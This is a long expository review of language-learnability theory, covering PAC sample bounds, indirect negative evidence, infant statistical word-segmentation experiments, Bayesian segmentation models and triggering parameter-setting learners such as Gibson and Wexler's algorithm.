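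The result on grammatical errors also assumes that adults never make mistakes. More seriously, no computer could run the ideal learner, because its predictions are uncomputable. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that a real learner could only approximate it, and that they do not know how much would be lost. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) wrote that real learning systems were still very far from acquiring a language through exposure alone. Large language models have since come much closer, though usually with far more text than any child hears.

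The ideal learner's programming language still gives it a bias. Chater and Vitányi estimate that describing the basic notation of a phrase-structure grammar would take a few hundred bits, or at most a few thousand. A learner without this notation would start at a disadvantage of roughly that size. The disadvantage would be much greater for a more elaborate theory, such as Chomsky's in the early 1980s.

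### How many examples does a finite class need?

A theory with a fixed list of parameters allows only finitely many grammars, and for finite classes there is a simple limit on how many examples a learner needs. It comes from a definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, presents the shortcomings of Gold's definition as part of the motivation for Valiant's. The learner has to be only "probably approximately correct". If it chooses any hypothesis that fits all its examples, this many are enough:

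m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

- m is the number of examples, drawn independently from a fixed distribution.
- |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class, which must include the true one, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- ε is the error rate we will tolerate on new examples from the same distribution.
- δ is the probability we will tolerate of drawing such an unrepresentative sample that the learner misses this target.

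The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples. Its chance of fitting all m training examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

For the 2³⁰ grammars that thirty two-way parameters allow, with ε and δ both at 0.05:

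m ≥ (20.8 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 476

So 476 examples are enough to choose among more than a billion grammars. With sixty parameters, the number of grammars is squared, but the number of examples needed rises only to 892.

However, these examples must include both grammatical and ungrammatical strings, each labelled as such. If the learner hears only correct sentences, the formula still guarantees that its grammar will probably accept at least 95 per cent of the sentences people say. But a grammar that accepts every string of words would do that too, so the subset problem remains. The formula also applies only if the learner can find a grammar that fits the examples. Berwick and Niyogi (1996), in *Learning from Triggers*, showed that a triggering learner can get stuck on the wrong grammar even with only three parameters.

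The formula does not depend on what the hypotheses are about. 476 examples would be enough whether the class was a billion grammars allowed by Universal Grammar or the billion programs that are exactly 30 bits long, provided the class contained the correct one.

The class doesn't need a hard limit either. The learner can instead choose the hypothesis with the highest prior among those that fit the examples, and ln(1/P) then replaces ln|H|, where P is the prior of the true hypothesis. A grammar with a prior of one in 2³⁰ again needs 476 examples, even if the class is infinite. Without such a preference, an infinite class can be impossible to learn. Chater and Vitányi note that almost any interesting class of languages is too flexible to be learnable in Valiant's sense, because there are arbitrarily large sets of strings for which every possible labelling fits some hypothesis in the class.

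### Can absence count as evidence?

Horning's learner rejected a grammar because certain strings were missing from its input. Linguists call such absences indirect negative evidence. This evidence can be strong. If English allowed *goed* alongside *went*, and *goed* made up a tenth of the past-tense uses of *go*, the chance of hearing a hundred such uses without a single *goed* would be about one in 38,000.

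Indirect negative evidence can solve the subset problem, but Gold's theorem still applies, because it covers texts in which *goed* is correct but first appears after a billion uses of *went*. Johnson therefore criticises empiricists who offered indirect negative evidence as an answer to Gold. Chater and Vitányi reply, in effect, that a learner need not prepare for such a text.

Scholz objects that learners who treat absence as evidence will also reject acceptable sentences. Someone who has never heard *wombat* and *soliloquy* in the same clause might conclude that grammar forbids the combination. Any finite sample lacks countless acceptable sentences, so a learner who inferred a rule from every gap would often be wrong.

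This is a decisive objection to a learner that rules out every form it has not heard, but a weaker one to a learner that estimates how often it should have heard the form. If each of the two words appears in one clause in 100,000, independently of the other, they should appear together once in ten billion clauses. Their absence from ten million clauses is therefore expected, and gives the learner almost no evidence about whether the combination is grammatical.

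Rare constructions are harder to learn about. If an acceptable construction occurs once in ten million sentences, about 65 per cent of children who hear 4.3 million sentences will never encounter it. A Bayesian learner who never encountered it would shift the odds towards a grammar without it by a factor of only about 1.5, so it would not wrongly ban the construction. But it also could not ban an unacceptable construction that would be just as rare if it were allowed. Adults often have firm opinions about such sentences. If they learned to reject *What will Selim sell his car and?*, they probably did so by treating it as an instance of a more general pattern, whose absence they had enough data to notice.

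The learner therefore needs to know which absences to count together. A child who groups sentences by their phrases will draw different conclusions from the same missing sentences than one who groups them by their individual words. Chater and Vitányi mention the assumption that a verb usually has one past-tense form, which makes every *went* evidence against *goed*. This assumption has to allow exceptions, because American English has both *dived* and *dove*. An empiricist has to explain how children acquire such assumptions, and a nativist has to show that general learning could not supply them.

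### From a restriction to Universal Grammar

Johnson reconstructs the nativist argument from Gold's theorem as follows. Without constraints, children can't learn natural languages unless they get negative evidence. They don't get it, but they learn these languages anyway, so there are constraints, and these must be innate.

The argument uses "learnable" in two senses. Gold's proof concerns identification from every possible text, and nobody has shown that children could manage that. Children do acquire languages under ordinary conditions, but Gold did not prove that they need constraints to do so. The last step, to innateness, also needs separate support, because innateness plays no part in Gold's model. A constraint could be innate, learned earlier, or a by-product of limited memory, if that limit changed which grammars the child could consider.

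Yang's claim about efficient learning is harder to dismiss. Horning, like Chater and Vitányi, shows that a learner can succeed with a very large hypothesis space, but only with a suitable prior and, in the case of an ideal learner, unlimited data and computation that no real learner could carry out. A child has a few years and an ordinary brain, so she must start with restrictions or preferences that favour the kinds of language people speak. The theorems apply equally to a fixed list of parameters and to a general preference for short descriptions, so they cannot show which of these a child has.

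## Can infants find words by counting syllables?

Learning theory leaves open which biases children have, so researchers have to test children. The best-known experiments concern how infants find words in speech, a problem that comes before grammar. Speakers do not reliably pause between words, so a baby who hears *prettybaby* has to work out that it contains *pretty* and *baby*, not *pre* and *ttybaby*.

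One clue is how well each syllable predicts the next. The transitional probability from syllable X to syllable Y is the proportion of X's occurrences that Y follows:

TP(X→Y) = frequency of XY / frequency of X

Suppose a baby has heard *pre* 50 times, 40 of them before *tty*, and has heard *tty* 200 times, 4 of them before *ba*. The transitional probability is 0.8 from *pre* to *tty* but 0.02 from *tty* to *ba*. Many different words can follow *pretty*, so the probability drops where the word ends.

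### Two minutes of invented words

*Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) tested whether babies can use this clue. Twenty-four eight-month-olds heard two minutes of synthetic speech containing four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *golabu*. The synthesiser spoke each word 45 times in random order, in a monotone and without pauses, so the babies heard a stream like *bidakupadotigolabubidaku*. Within a word, each syllable perfectly predicted the next. No word came twice in a row, so any of the other three could follow it, and the transitional probability at a word boundary was about 0.33.

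Each baby then sat on a parent's lap while a light blinked to one side. When the baby turned towards it, a loudspeaker repeated a three-syllable string until the baby looked away. Babies who have become very familiar with a sound tend to listen longer to a new one. On average, these babies listened to the invented words for 7.97 seconds and to the same syllables in unfamiliar orders for 8.85 seconds. Some of the babies had learned a different set of words, so the strings that were words for one group were the unfamiliar strings for the other. A preference for particular strings therefore could not explain the result.

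That test only required the babies to notice syllable orders they had never heard. In a second experiment, another 24 babies had to distinguish words from "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the start of the next. For instance, the babies heard *pigola* whenever *golatu* followed *daropi*. They listened to part-words for 7.60 seconds and to words for 6.77. The differences in both experiments were under a second but statistically significant.

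The babies had heard each word about three times as often as each part-word, so they might have tracked how common whole strings were. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) made words and part-words equally common, and babies could still tell them apart.

Whether learners store words is less clear. Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler exposed adults to invented words with the patterns ABX, YBC and AZC, where each letter stands for a syllable. The adults could not distinguish these from ABC, a "phantom word" they had never heard, though each pair of its syllables occurred in the words they had. This suggests that they had learned which syllables go together without storing any words. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat (2012) argue in *Beyond transitional probability computations* that people can extract word-like units from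 statistics alone.

Bates and Elman, writing in the issue of *Science* that published the 1996 experiments, said the experiments had "proven that babies can learn". Saffran and colleagues were more cautious, suggesting that some of early development might come from "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms rather than innate knowledge". They left open whether the mechanism was specific to language.

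Later evidence favours a general mechanism. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, review experiments in which people learned similar regularities in musical tones, sequences of visual objects and the arrangement of objects in scenes. Other species show such learning too. It involves many brain regions instead of one dedicated circuit. But Aslin and Saffran add that learners clearly encode the information differently in different domains.

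### Yang's test on real speech

The invented words all had three syllables, but most words that adults say to small children are much shorter. Yang tested the method on 226,178 words of child-directed English, which had 263,660 syllables in total, or about 1.17 per word. He removed the spaces between words but left the breaks between utterances. His program then calculated the transitional probabilities and put a boundary wherever the probability was lower than at the transitions on either side.

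He measured precision, the percentage of the program's words that were real words in the right place, and recall, the percentage of the real words that it found. If the program divides *in the park* into *inthe* and *park*, one of its two words is right, so precision is 50 per cent. It has found one of the three real words, so recall is 33 per cent.

Over the whole sample, precision was 41.6 per cent and recall 23.3 per cent. The method fails because it cannot place boundaries at two neighbouring transitions, since each would need a lower probability than the other. It can put a boundary before *the* or after it, but not both, so it can never isolate a one-syllable word in the middle of an utterance. In Yang's sample, a one-syllable word was followed by another one 85 per cent of the time. More data would not help, since the problem is the rule for placing boundaries.

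Yang then added the assumption that a word has only one main stress, so two stressed syllables must belong to different words. The program can therefore divide *bigbadwolf* into three words without any statistics. In *languageacquisition*, it needs to look for a dip only between the two stressed syllables.

His most successful program kept the stress rule but dropped the statistics. It stores any utterance with only one main stress as a word, and can then recognise that word in longer utterances. Up to a tenth of utterances to children are single words, so the program has many words to start with. Children's errors suggest that they do something similar. A child who says *I was have* has apparently divided *behave* into *be* and *have*, and one who says *two dults* has taken the *a* off *adult*.

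| Yang's program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dips in transitional probability | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Dips, with one main stress per word | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Stress and stored words, no transitional probabilities | 81.5% | 90.1% |

Yang concludes that statistical learning is not enough without knowledge of the structure of speech, and he treats the stress rule as a simple principle of Universal Grammar. He later argues similarly about parameters. The figures show that this use of transitional probability cannot segment English, but the case for an innate stress rule is weaker.

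### Is the stress rule innate?

Yang took his pronunciations from a dictionary that gives main stress to most one-syllable words, including many that speakers rarely stress. Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation*, checked the twenty most common words in their own sample of child-directed speech. The same dictionary marks stress on all of them except *the* and *a*, although people nearly always leave words like *you*, *is* and *to* unstressed. With these markings, a program can find many word boundaries without having to learn them.

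With more realistic stress, *in the park* has one stressed syllable, so Yang's rule would not divide it. His last program would store the whole phrase as a word.

Börschinger and Johnson (2014), in *Exploring the Role of Stress in Bayesian Word Segmentation using Adaptor Grammars*, report that Constantine Lignos got similar scores when he ran versions of Yang's program with grammatical words unstressed, but that stress contributed only about 2.5 percentage points. So most of the success seems to come from reusing stored words, a strategy that isn't obviously specific to language.

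Börschinger and Johnson also tested whether a learner could discover the stress rule. Their Bayesian model learned words and stress patterns together from up to 10,000 child-directed utterances. One version allowed at most one main stress per word, while another allowed any stress pattern. With 100 utterances and no information about which consonants can begin or end words, stress improved the restricted version's score by about 8 points and the unrestricted version's by 3. By around 500 utterances, the gap had almost disappeared. The unrestricted version had learned that words with two main stresses were very improbable.

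This shows that the rule need not be innate, though it doesn't prove that babies learn it, since the model could process its input far more thoroughly than a baby can. In Bayesian terms, the restricted version has a hard bias that helps only while data are scarce.

Babies must learn how their own language uses stress. Phillips and Pearl (2015) point out in *Evaluating language acquisition strategies* that English words tend to begin with a stressed syllable and French words tend to end with one. English-learning babies tend to rely on syllable statistics at about seven months and on stress at about nine. One plausible explanation is that they use these statistics to find a first set of words, then learn from those words where stress usually falls.

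### Better statistical learners

Yang tested one way of using statistics, and he acknowledged that others might do better. The Bayesian models of Goldwater and colleagues look for the vocabulary that best explains everything the learner has heard, instead of looking for dips. Their simpler model treats each word as independent of the one before. After *n* words, the probability that the next word is *w* is:

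P(w) = (n_w + α × P₀(w)) / (n + α)

Here n_w is the number of times *w* has already occurred, and α controls how likely new words are. P₀(w) is the probability of generating *w* as a new word, which falls with each added sound. If α is 20, a word that occurred 10 times in the first 1,000 words has a probability of about one in 100. A particular new word of four sounds, drawn from 50 equally likely sounds, has a probability of about one in 320 million. The model therefore gives higher probability to explanations of speech that frequently reuse a small stock of short words.

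Goldwater and colleagues tested this on 9,790 utterances spoken to children, transcribed as speech sounds instead of syllables. Precision was 61.9 per cent and recall was 47.6 per cent. The model often ran words together, as in *what'sthat* and *doyou*. In the sample, *that* made up 2.4 per cent of all words but 46 per cent of the words after *what's*. A learner that assumes words are independent can account for such a strong link only by treating *what'sthat* as one word. Goldwater and colleagues proved that any reasonable model with this assumption will make such errors if it finds its best solution.

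Their second model lets each word help to predict the next. Precision rose to 75.2 per cent and recall to 69.6, without any information about stress. Hu and Guo (2025), in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation*, rebuilt both models and again found that the second did better. (Neither model's scores are directly comparable with Yang's, because the samples and the units differ.)

The second model has the larger hypothesis space, since it can also represent a language whose words are independent. It does better because the first model assumes that words are independent, which is false of English. Its advantage is that it can find regularities among words as well as within them. This is not obviously specific to language, since many kinds of sequences have patterns on more than one level. Goldwater and colleagues point to a Bayesian model, based on similar principles, of how people learn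 groups of shapes.

Both models are ideal learners that went through the whole sample 20,000 times. Pearl, Goldwater and Steyvers (2010) therefore developed versions with more realistic limits on memory and processing. Phillips and Pearl describe one version that processes utterances one at a time and mostly re-evaluates boundaries in the latest one. Phillips and Pearl (2012) found that such limits appeared to improve performance when the input consisted of syllables.

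English may also be an unrepresentative test. Yang suggested that transitional probabilities might be more informative in languages with longer words, such as Turkish. In 2015, Phillips and Pearl tested the Bayesian approach on English, German, Spanish, Italian, Farsi, Hungarian and Japanese, and it did well in all seven. A simpler method, which stores whole utterances and subtracts known words from later ones, did well in all seven only when Phillips and Pearl also accepted "reasonable errors". Such errors can be useful to a child. For example, if she separates a meaningful ending from a Hungarian word, she has made an error by the standard of written words, but she has found a unit she will need for grammar.

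Neural networks can learn word boundaries in many more languages. In *BabyLM's First Words*, Goriely and Buttery (2025) trained networks to predict the next phoneme in transcripts of child-directed speech from 31 languages. Phonemes are the basic sounds that distinguish words, and the transcripts did not mark word boundaries. The networks' errors peaked at the beginnings of words, so Goriely and Buttery could use the peaks to divide the text into words. They also found information about word boundaries in the networks' internal activity.

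### What do babies count?

Yang's strongest argument, which does not depend on stress, is that babies who use transitional probabilities between syllables must already treat syllables as units. A baby could instead track infinitely many other probabilities, such as the probability that a syllable rhymes with the next or that two neighbouring vowels are both nasal. Yang thinks treating syllables as units is plausibly innate, and cites studies of newborns.

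Aslin and Saffran, who helped to start this line of research, also think that having too many possible statistics to track is a serious problem. Part of their answer is that earlier learning narrows the search. A baby begins by tracking sequences of syllables, and once she knows some words, she can track sequences of words as well. That explains how she might come to use words as units, but not how she comes to start with syllables.

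The Bayesian models show that learners may not need to identify syllables before they can find words. Goldwater and colleagues gave their models individual speech sounds, and relatively few of the models' errors put a word boundary inside a syllable. They also cite work suggesting that a similar model could learn syllables and words together. But their models and the networks of Goriely and Buttery received phonemes that people had already identified, with each word pronounced the same way every time. Babies hear continuous sound that varies with the speaker and the surrounding words, and they must find the units in it themselves. Even if they need an innate bias to do this, it may be a general feature of hearing and not specific to speech.

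## How do triggering models set a grammar, and where do they fail?

Once children know some words, they have to work out how their language combines them. Chomsky compared the principles and parameters of Universal Grammar to a fixed network connected to a box of switches. Experience sets each switch to one of two positions.

Comparing parameters to switches doesn't explain how a child decides which switch to move. Linguists mostly assumed that each setting has its own trigger, a sentence that is grammatical only under that setting, so a child who hears it knows which setting to choose. Gibson and Wexler (1994), in *Triggers*, turned this assumption into an explicit procedure and found that the procedure could fail even with three switches.

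### The Triggering Learning Algorithm

Gibson and Wexler's learner starts with some setting for every parameter and then does the following with each sentence it hears:

1. Try to parse the sentence, that is, to assign it a structure. If the current grammar allows this, change nothing.
2. Otherwise, choose one parameter at random and switch it.
3. Try to parse the same sentence again. If this works, keep the new setting. If not, switch the parameter back and wait for the next sentence.

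Under the Single Value Constraint, the learner may change only one parameter at a time, and under the Greediness Constraint, it keeps a change only if the sentence now parses. Gibson and Wexler wanted a learner that was plausible as a model of a small child. Their learner remembers no earlier sentences or grammars, processes each sentence at most twice, and never reorganises its whole grammar at once.

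The learner doesn't know which parameter a sentence bears on, so a change can take it further from the target grammar. Gibson and Wexler proved that it will still reach the target eventually if, from every wrong grammar, some sentence of the target language can lead it to correct a wrong setting. Suppose there are *n* parameters, and at every wrong grammar the next sentence has a probability of at least *q* of causing such a correction. Then from any starting point the learner has a probability of at least *q*ⁿ of reaching the target within *n* sentences. That probability may be tiny, but the learner can keep trying forever, as in Gold's model, so the chance that it still hasn't succeeded shrinks to zero.

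An earlier draft had a faulty proof that the learner eventually reaches the target. The proof relied on the fact that each route that avoids the target forever has a probability of zero. Niyogi and Berwick (1993) pointed out in *Formalizing Triggers* that there are uncountably many such routes, so their combined probability can still be above zero. Similarly, a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.3, or any other single value, yet it is below 0.5 half the time. The published proof avoids this mistake, but its condition about helpful sentences turns out to be a serious restriction.

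### Three switches and eight grammars

Gibson and Wexler tested the algorithm on three parameters. One sets whether the subject comes before or after the rest of the clause, and another sets whether the object comes before or after the verb. The third is verb-second, or V2, which moves the tensed verb of a main clause into second position, after whatever phrase comes first. German has V2, so the verb comes second both in *Hans kauft das Buch* ("Hans buys the book") and in *Das Buch kaufte Hans gestern* (word for word, "the book bought Hans yesterday"). In subordinate clauses the verb stays at the end (*dass Hans das Buch kauft*, "that Hans the book buys"), so Gibson and Wexler, like many linguists, treat German as a subject-object-verb language with V2 switched on.

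The table shows some of the word orders each grammar allows. S, V and O stand for subject, verb and object, Aux for an auxiliary such as *has*, and Adv for an adverb.

| Grammar | Subject, verb and object | With an auxiliary | With an adverb first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | V O S | Aux V O S | Adv V O S |
| OVS | O V S | O V Aux S | Adv O V S |
| SVO (English) | S V O | S Aux V O | Adv S V O |
| SOV | S O V | S O V Aux | Adv S O V |
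| VOS + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux V O, O Aux V S | Adv V O S |
| OVS + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux O V, O Aux V S | Adv V O S |
| SVO + V2 | S V O, O V S | S Aux V O, O Aux S V | Adv V S O |
| SOV + V2 (German) | S V O, O V S | S Aux O V, O Aux S V | Adv V S O |

When sentences with no object or two objects are included, each grammar without V2 allows 12 patterns and each grammar with V2 allows 18. No grammar's patterns are a subset of another's, so the subset problem doesn't arise. The learner also already knows which noun phrase is the subject and which is the object, perhaps from the situation.

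Gibson and Wexler call a sentence a global trigger if it settles one parameter whatever the values of the others. Without V2, a sentence with its subject before its verb would be a global trigger, because it would show that the language puts subjects first. But a V2 language that puts subjects last can also move one to the front. The same kind of interaction affects every parameter, and the eight grammars have no global triggers, only local ones, which settle one parameter if the others already have particular values.

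### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose that a child learning English currently has the grammar VOS + V2. This is a bad guess, but it allows *Hans bought the book*, because V2 can move the subject to the front. In fact it allows all six English patterns without an adverb. Then she hears *Yesterday Hans bought the book*, which has the order Adv S V O, and her grammar can't parse it. She has three options:

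- Put subjects first. Her grammar becomes SVO + V2, which requires Adv V S O.
- Put objects before verbs. Her grammar becomes OVS + V2, which requires Adv V O S.
- Switch off V2. Her grammar becomes VOS, which also requires Adv V O S.

None of these lets her parse the sentence, so she goes back to VOS + V2. The same happens with the other five adverb patterns. She could reach English by switching both the subject parameter and V2, but neither change helps on its own, and she can change only one parameter at a time. Gibson and Wexler call such a grammar a local maximum, by analogy with a climber who only goes uphill and ends up on a minor peak.

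A child learning English could easily reach this dead end. If she started with VOS, she couldn't parse any English sentence. Switching the subject parameter would let her parse all 12 English sentence patterns and give her the English grammar, while switching on V2 would let her parse only six and lead her to the dead end. Because she picks which parameter to switch at random, a third of children who start from VOS would never learn English.

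Gibson and Wexler used a computer to check all 56 combinations of a starting grammar and a different target grammar. They listed six in which the learner can't reach the target. In all six, the starting grammar has V2 and the target doesn't.

### Counting with a Markov chain

Berwick and Niyogi showed that this list was too short. They treated the learner as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Each grammar is a state. For *n* parameters, the probability of moving from grammar *s* to a neighbouring grammar *k* after one sentence is:

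P(s → k) = (1/n) × the total probability of the target sentences that k can parse and s cannot

The factor 1/n is the chance of choosing the parameter that separates the two grammars. If they differ in more than one parameter, the probability of moving directly between them is zero.

A learner of English who currently has OVS can't parse any of the 12 English patterns, which we treat as equally common. SOV, one parameter away, allows two of them, S V and Adv S V, so she moves there with probability 2/12 × 1/3 = 1/18. From SOV she will eventually reach English. But OVS + V2 is also one parameter away and allows three of the English patterns (S V, S V O and S Aux V), so she moves there with probability 3/12 × 1/3 = 1/12. From OVS + V2 she can move only to VOS + V2, the dead end. No English pattern can take her from OVS to VOS.

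She is thus one and a half times as likely to take the bad route as the good one, and fails with probability 3/5. (Berwick and Niyogi print lower figures, 0.4 in their text and 0.33 in a table, but the patterns they list give 0.6.)

Gibson and Wexler's program checked only whether a route to the target grammar exists. There is one from OVS, so the program counted that start as safe. Berwick and Niyogi also checked whether the learner could first reach a grammar from which it can't get to the target. They found that 12 of the 56 combinations of starting grammar and target were unreliable, including six new ones that all start without V2.

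The same method gives learning times. Berwick and Niyogi calculate that the learner needs about 35 sentences on average, with a standard deviation of 22, when all patterns are equally common. This average is finite only if there are no dead ends, because a learner who gets stuck never reaches the target. VOS is a target without dead ends, and the learner almost certainly reaches it within 100 sentences, even from the worst starting point. Berwick and Niyogi present this as a way to measure the poverty of the stimulus, because it counts the sentences that a given learner needs. Any child hears more than 35 sentences, but the calculation assumes that languages differ in only three ways, and real languages differ in far more.

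### Would a less careful learner do better?

Berwick and Niyogi also tried a learner called Random Step, which drops the Greediness Constraint. When it can't parse a sentence, it switches a parameter at random and keeps the change without checking whether it helped. It was faster than the Triggering Learning Algorithm, and it never got stuck, because a learner with a wrong grammar eventually hears a sentence it can't parse and then moves on. A version that could jump to any of the eight grammars was faster still.

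These results undermine Gibson and Wexler's defence of Greediness. They feared that a learner without it would keep moving away from the target. In this space such a learner does move away, but it soon comes back because the space is so small.

Random Step becomes far too slow when there are many parameters. If it changes one parameter at a time and starts one change away from the target, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 changes on average to get there, where n is the number of parameters. That is seven changes for three parameters, but more than a billion for thirty. A child hears perhaps a few million sentences. Berwick and Niyogi acknowledged that Random Step's speed might be due to their choice of parameters, and that the effect of adding more was an open question.

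Greediness could make a large space manageable if the language supplied enough clear triggers. Suppose one sentence in ten is a global trigger for some parameter that the learner still has wrong. With thirty parameters, the learner picks the right one to switch one time in thirty, so each correction takes about 300 sentences. Thirty corrections would take about 9,000 sentences, and none would lead the learner away from the target grammar. The three-parameter space, however, has no global triggers.

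### Defaults and maturation

Gibson and Wexler hoped to fix the algorithm by controlling the child's initial parameter settings. Setting all three parameters in advance doesn't work, because from each of the eight possible starting grammars the child can get stuck before reaching some target grammar. Leaving all three unset doesn't work either, because even the order S V depends on both the subject parameter and V2. The child may set only one parameter at a time, so she could never set the first.

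Starting with V2 off and the other two parameters unset does work. In any language without V2, the order of subject and verb then sets the subject parameter correctly, and a sentence with an object sets the other one. Children learning a language with V2 can start from any setting, because those targets have no dead ends. But a child who guesses at an unset parameter, or hears a few misleading sentences, may still end up with a grammar that leads to a dead end.

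Gibson and Wexler therefore suggested that children can't change the V2 setting at first. They might become able to change it at a certain age, as the brain matures, or after failing to parse enough sentences. By then, a child learning English should already have the right word order and no reason to change V2.

This makes failure unlikely but not impossible, and Berwick and Niyogi pointed out that one can calculate how unlikely. Suppose that a child learning English has guessed OVS while V2 is locked. She chooses between two open parameters, and 2 of the 12 patterns help, so each sentence gives her a 1/12 chance of leaving. If V2 unlocks after *t* sentences, her chance of ending up in the dead end is:

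(11/12)ᵗ × 3/5

That is 0.8 per cent after 50 sentences and about 0.01 per cent after 100, so even a short delay is enough in this space.

It isn't clear that the remedy extends to real languages. Gibson and Wexler removed a few patterns from their eight grammars and produced a space in which no default and no order of unlocking parameters would keep the learner from getting stuck. They left open whether real parameters avoid this problem. Wexler (2015), in *Do any of our Models of Parameter-Setting Work*, recalls that Stefano Bertolo and colleagues later expanded the system to 13 parameters, hoping that more realistic detail would make learning easier, but that it made the problem worse.

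Maturation also predicts that children learning languages like Dutch or German go through a stage without V2. No such stage is visible in their speech. Wexler reports that 47 Dutch children between about one and a half and three years old put 953 of 964 tensed verbs in first or second position, where adults put them, and 606 of 626 untensed verbs at the end of the clause. Any stage without V2 must therefore end before children start combining words. That is possible, but it leaves the maturation hypothesis without supporting evidence.

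### Learners that wait for clear evidence

A trigger is ambiguous if it fits several settings. The order S V O fits five of the eight grammars, including those of English and German. The Triggering Learning Algorithm guesses when a trigger is ambiguous, and the dead ends result from wrong guesses that it can't undo. Other linguists therefore designed learners that ignore ambiguous sentences and wait for unambiguous ones.

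In *Charting the Learning Path*, Dresher (1999) defends a cue-based model of word stress that he developed with Jonathan Kaye. In such a model, children know innately what to look for. For example, stress in some languages depends on whether a syllable is heavy, meaning roughly that it has a long vowel or ends in a consonant. The learner starts by assuming that weight doesn't matter, and gives this up if words with the same number of syllables have stress in different places, as *Canada* and *agenda* do. Because each cue belongs to one parameter, the learner never has to guess which parameter caused an error. But the theory must then include innate cues as well as innate parameters, and Wexler objects that Dresher and Kaye's cues were not enough to learn even their own stress system.

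David Lightfoot proposed cues for syntax. His cue for verb-second (V2) order is a phrase other than the subject at the start of a sentence, followed immediately by the tensed verb, as in German *Das Buch kaufte Hans* ("Hans bought the book"). Wexler points out that Japanese and Korean put objects before verbs and let speakers leave out the subject. A Japanese child therefore often hears sentences that consist of an object and a tensed verb, and Lightfoot's cue would lead her to conclude wrongly that Japanese has V2.

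The linguist Janet Fodor tried to do without a separate list of cues. In her Structural Triggers Learner, each parameter setting is a small piece of sentence structure, such as a verb phrase with the object first. When the current grammar can't parse a sentence, the learner tries again with all the pieces available. If there is only one way to complete the parse, it adopts the pieces it used. If there is more than one, it detects the ambiguity and learns nothing from the ambiguous part of the sentence.

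Fodor's learner parses a sentence only once, with an enlarged grammar, though it must still notice every point where another analysis is possible. This takes much less work than an approach Gibson and Wexler had considered, in which the learner tests a parameter by trying every grammar with a particular value for it. With ten parameters, that learner would have to try 512 grammars on a single sentence, which Gibson and Wexler thought far too many for a child.

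Waiting for clear evidence also takes time. In *Modeling the Effect of Cross-Language Ambiguity on Human Syntax Acquisition*, Sakas examines whether Fodor's learner could succeed with reasonable time and effort when languages share many sentence patterns. If each sentence depended on ten parameters and were ambiguous about each half the time, independently, a strict learner that rejects any sentence with an ambiguity could use only one in 1,024. How long such a learner must wait therefore depends on how ambiguous real languages are. In *Research*, a summary of his work, Sakas reports that each of several learning algorithms is efficient only under a narrow range of linguistic conditions, and that these conditions are quite different for each algorithm.

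### A search through 3,000 languages

Nobody can yet write out the complete grammar of every human language, so Sakas and Fodor's group built a domain of more than 3,000 artificial languages defined by 13 parameters. The parameters include whether verbs undergo V2-like movement, whether speakers may omit subjects, whether question words move to the front, and whether a preposition can stand apart from its object. Because the group specified every language completely, a computer could check which sentence patterns are compatible with only one setting of a parameter.

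*Who did you give the book to?* illustrates one of the best triggers. The preposition *to* is separated from its object, *who*, which can happen in these languages only if the grammar allows stranded prepositions. The trigger is also available in every language with that setting. Wexler, who is critical of the project, asked a colleague for a real language that broke the rule, and neither of them could think of a clear one.

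In Wexler's summary of the full results, five of the 13 parameters had enough unambiguous triggers for both settings. Another five had enough only for the non-default setting, which needn't be a problem, because a learner that starts with the default only needs evidence for leaving it. The remaining three lacked triggers even for the non-default setting in some languages. One of these concerns whether every sentence must begin with a topic, and 23 per cent of the languages where this is optional had no unambiguous evidence that it is. If a language also lets speakers drop topics, a sentence that doesn't begin with a topic may never have had one, or the speaker may have dropped it.

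In *Disambiguating Syntactic Triggers*, Sakas and Fodor report that they found unambiguous triggers for every non-default setting in every language of the domain, but they needed conditional triggers, which are unambiguous only once the learner knows something else. Conditional triggers might also help with Lightfoot's cue. A child who already knows that her language puts objects after verbs can take an object before a tensed verb as evidence of V2, while a child learning Japanese would know not to. Sakas and Fodor conclude that learners which rely only on unambiguous evidence should be reconsidered, though they add that it has yet to be shown whether their approach is psychologically plausible.

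Wexler's main objection is that the triggers may be clear only because the languages are simple. In the domain, a sentence with an indirect object but no direct object proves that speakers may drop topics. English speakers don't drop topics this way, yet they answer *Who did you tell the story to?* with *I told Bill*. In the domain, a subject after an object in the middle of a sentence also proves that subjects come last, but Italian allows verb-object-subject order and most linguists don't analyse it as a subject-last language. Adding parameters can only make this worse, because a pattern with one analysis among 3,000 languages may have a second among 30,000, and adding grammars never removes an analysis.

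I find this objection persuasive as a warning about particular triggers, but it doesn't show that real languages lack enough clear evidence. *Syntactic diversity and language learnability* (Crisma, Guardiano and Longobardi, 2020) presents a list of questions that can set 94 two-way parameters in 69 real languages from several families, using only examples of allowed forms. Such examples can therefore be enough, at least for those parameters. This doesn't establish whether a one-year-old could ask the right questions in the right order.

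### Does grammar change overnight?

Triggering models also predict sudden changes in how children speak. In these models, the child has one grammar at a time, and hearing a single sentence can switch a parameter. Every sentence the child says that depends on this parameter should then follow the new setting, so a child who has been putting objects before verbs would abruptly start putting them after. But much of children's speech changes gradually. English-speaking children, for instance, leave out fewer and fewer subjects over months.

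A gradual rise in children's average use of a new form doesn't refute the triggering model on its own. If a hundred children each switched grammars overnight but at different ages, the average would still rise smoothly. Stronger evidence against the model comes from individual children who keep using an old form alongside the new one, which is hard to explain if a learner has only one grammar at a time.

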